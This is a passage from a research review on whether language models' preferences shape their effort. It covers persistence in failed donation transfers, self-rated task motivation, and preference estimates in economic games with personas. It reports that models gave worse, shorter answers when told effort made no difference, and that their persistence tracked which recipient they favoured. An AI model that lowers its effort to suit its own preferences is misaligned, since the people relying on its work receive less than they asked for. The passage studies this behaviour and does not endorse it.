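An exploratory experiment comes closest to measuring effort. The researchers asked models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 tried three times to pay an animal charity, then asked the user what to do. The average number of attempts correlated with how much a model said it would like a donation to that recipient, with coefficients of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

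This evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each model had only about 16 usable conditions, so chance alone could produce a correlation near 0.5. All three correlations are positive, but they are not independent because the models faced the same recipients. The researchers also removed runs in which a model refused. GPT-5.5 refused in 47 of 50 runs for each of two political campaigns, which left only three runs per campaign to measure its persistence. Gemini reached the 300-turn limit in 12.5% of its runs, so the data understate its persistence for some recipients.

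How often Claude and Gemini tried depended on who chose the recipient as well as on who the recipient was. They tried most often when the user let them choose, more often than when the user named one of the recipients they tended to choose.

### Self-reported motivation

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports a link between motivation and work across a much wider range of tasks. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two rounds of rating.

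In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks, expecting to do the one they picked. They tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task was rated 12 points higher on average than the other. The researchers stopped each session after the choice and had the models do the tasks in other sessions. A language model then graded the results. Ratings made before a task correlated with overall performance (0.33), apparent effort (0.31) and answer length (0.18).

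The main difficulty is that the tasks differed in more than their ratings. One low-rated task was counting from 1 to 1 billion, which no model can complete in a single answer, while explaining code, which language models do well, got high ratings. A model that rates tasks by how well it expects to do them would produce the same correlations without trying any harder at the ones it likes. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* makes a similar objection. Ratings of mastery and fear contributed to the models' overall motivation scores, which supports this objection.

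The ratings may also repeat what people say about tasks. They correlated at 0.47 with people's guesses about what would motivate a typical human. The models also gave high motivation ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they can't do.

To avoid comparing different tasks, the researchers ran a further experiment that kept the task the same and added a sentence to it. Models gave shorter and worse answers when told that their effort would make no real difference, so there was no point in trying hard. Sentences meant to motivate, such as a promise of \$1,000, had mixed effects. The discouraging sentence comes close to an instruction to do less, so its effect resembles that of Zhou and Ackerman's exhortation, but in the opposite direction.

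### Why the experiments disagree

The four studies varied different things and measured different kinds of work.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Link with preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slama and colleagues | Who would get a donation | Accuracy and task success | Mixed and under 1 point on BoolQ; none detected on longer tasks |
| Zhou and Ackerman | The prize for winning | Quality of writing | None detected |
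| Betley and colleagues | Who would get a transfer | Attempts before giving up | Correlations of 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Nahum and colleagues | The task | Judged performance and effort | Correlations of 0.33 and 0.31 |

The study by Nahum and colleagues does not necessarily conflict with the null result, because a model can perform better on tasks it prefers without working harder for outcomes it prefers. The persistence results are harder to reconcile with the null result, because the task was the same for every recipient.

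One possible explanation is that persistence is a series of choices. After every error, the model decides whether to try again or stop. It can see the recipient's name each time, and no number of attempts is obviously correct. Writing an essay offers fewer points where a preference could affect the model's behavior. The competition prompt also told models to focus solely on the essay topic, which may have made the prize seem irrelevant, although an exhortation in the same prompt still worked.

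The correlation could also come from reluctance to help the lowest-ranked recipients. The recipients ranged from UNICEF to political campaigns and the Chinese Communist Party. If a model gives up early on recipients it is uneasy about and treats all the others alike, persistence will correlate with liking even though no recipient makes the model try harder than usual. Zhou and Ackerman's results with harmful prizes and unpopular policies show the same pattern. Researchers could test this by repeating the failed transfer with only recipients the model likes, such as a dozen charities that it ranks clearly and has no objection to. If the correlation disappeared, reluctance would be the better explanation.

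Betley and colleagues also tested larger models than most of those in the writing experiment, and preferences might affect behaviour more in more capable models. Running both experiments on the same models would show whether the difference in models matters, and whether it matters that one study asked models to rate single outcomes while the other inferred utilities from pairwise choices.

### Separating preferences from mistakes in games

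Even when preferences do affect what an agent does, its actions can misrepresent them, because an agent may plan badly or choose carelessly. Abels and colleagues, in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and decision errors together. They studied three open-weight models in three games, each with a scripted partner whose rule the prompt disclosed:

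- In the *public goods game*, each player gets 10 tokens per round and contributes some of them. A contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor, but more than one to the two players together.
- In the *collective-risk game*, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
- In the *common-pool game*, both draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

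Choices in each game also affect an environmental score. The agent's utility is

$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}|X - Y| + \theta_{env}E,$$

where $X$ is its own earnings, $Y$ the partner's earnings and $E$ the environmental score. The $\theta$ terms are the weights on money, altruism, equality and the environment. (The researchers also divide by 10, which doesn't change the ranking of outcomes.)

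Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing it costs the agent 0.4 and gives the partner 0.8. If the agent cares only about money, contributing is worthwhile within a single round when

$$-0.4(1-\theta_a) + 0.8\,\theta_a > 0,$$

which means $\theta_a$ must be above one third.

An agent loses 0.4 in the current round for each token it contributes, so refusing to contribute looks selfish. But a selfish agent that plans ahead may contribute. If its partner copies its previous contribution, each token brings back 0.8 in the next round, so the agent gains overall by contributing in every round except the last.

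| Agent | Before the last round | Last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish, plans ahead | Contributes | Keeps everything |
| Selfish, considers only this round | Keeps everything | Keeps everything |
| Values both players' earnings equally | Contributes | Contributes |

An analysis that assumed perfect planning could mistake the second agent's short-sightedness for a different set of preferences. To avoid this, Abels and colleagues give each of the 11 possible contributions the probability

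$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\right] + \frac{\epsilon}{11}.$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the choice probability for an agent that considers all the remaining rounds, and $p_{\text{one}}$ is the probability for one that considers only the current round. The agent plans one round ahead with probability $\omega$ and picks at random with probability $\epsilon$. Other parameters let it favour better actions only loosely, discount later rounds and repeat its last action. The researchers estimate all these parameters together with the preference weights, so uncertainty about the agent's planning carries over into the estimates of its preferences. They acknowledge that the fit may not uniquely separate planning from preferences.

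They also estimated the same weights from 15 *elicitation instruments*, mostly established tests in which the model makes one-off choices, such as dividing tokens with a stranger or giving up tokens for an environmental cause. Without a persona, all three models valued the other person's earnings about as much as their own in these tests, but almost not at all in the games.

Poor planning can't explain the whole difference, because the models still earned more for themselves than the preferences measured by the instruments predicted in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for. Perhaps a model treats a dictator-style question as a test of generosity and a game as something to win.

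### How far personas set the priorities

For the 23 personas with target weights, the estimated weights correlated with the targets at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the elicitation tests. These correlations are high in large part because the models followed extreme targets well. The table gives average estimates for some of the targets.

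| Weight | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from elicitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Equality | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

In the games, personas that should have given money a weight of one third behaved almost the same on average as those that should have given it one half. A prose prompt can therefore make an agent selfish or generous, but is much less reliable for setting a balance between several goals.

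The estimates also varied by game. A persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. Part of the drop in the common-pool game may be a measurement problem, because restraint there can protect both the stock and the agent's own earnings. An agent's choices may therefore not show which of the two it cares about.

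Abels and colleagues fitted preferences and error rates in one game, then used them without refitting to predict choices in the other two. The transferred model usually predicted the exact choice at least as well as an ideal planner with the persona's intended weights. The exceptions were predictions of Qwen's play in the common-pool game and of Muse's public goods play from its common-pool play. The collective-risk game was the best source for predicting both of the others.

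The transferred model also assigned higher probabilities than the ideal planner to the choices the agents made, but this comparison is less fair. The ideal planner gives almost no probability to any action except the best one, so every other choice an agent makes counts heavily against it. The transferred model accounts for how often the agent departs from its best option, which could improve its predictions even if the preference weights did not carry over.

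All three games use tokens, a single partner and a choice from 0 to 10, so the agent may partly be carrying over a way of playing this kind of game. Predicting how carefully the same agent does a different kind of work, such as writing a grant abstract, would be a harder test of the fitted preferences.
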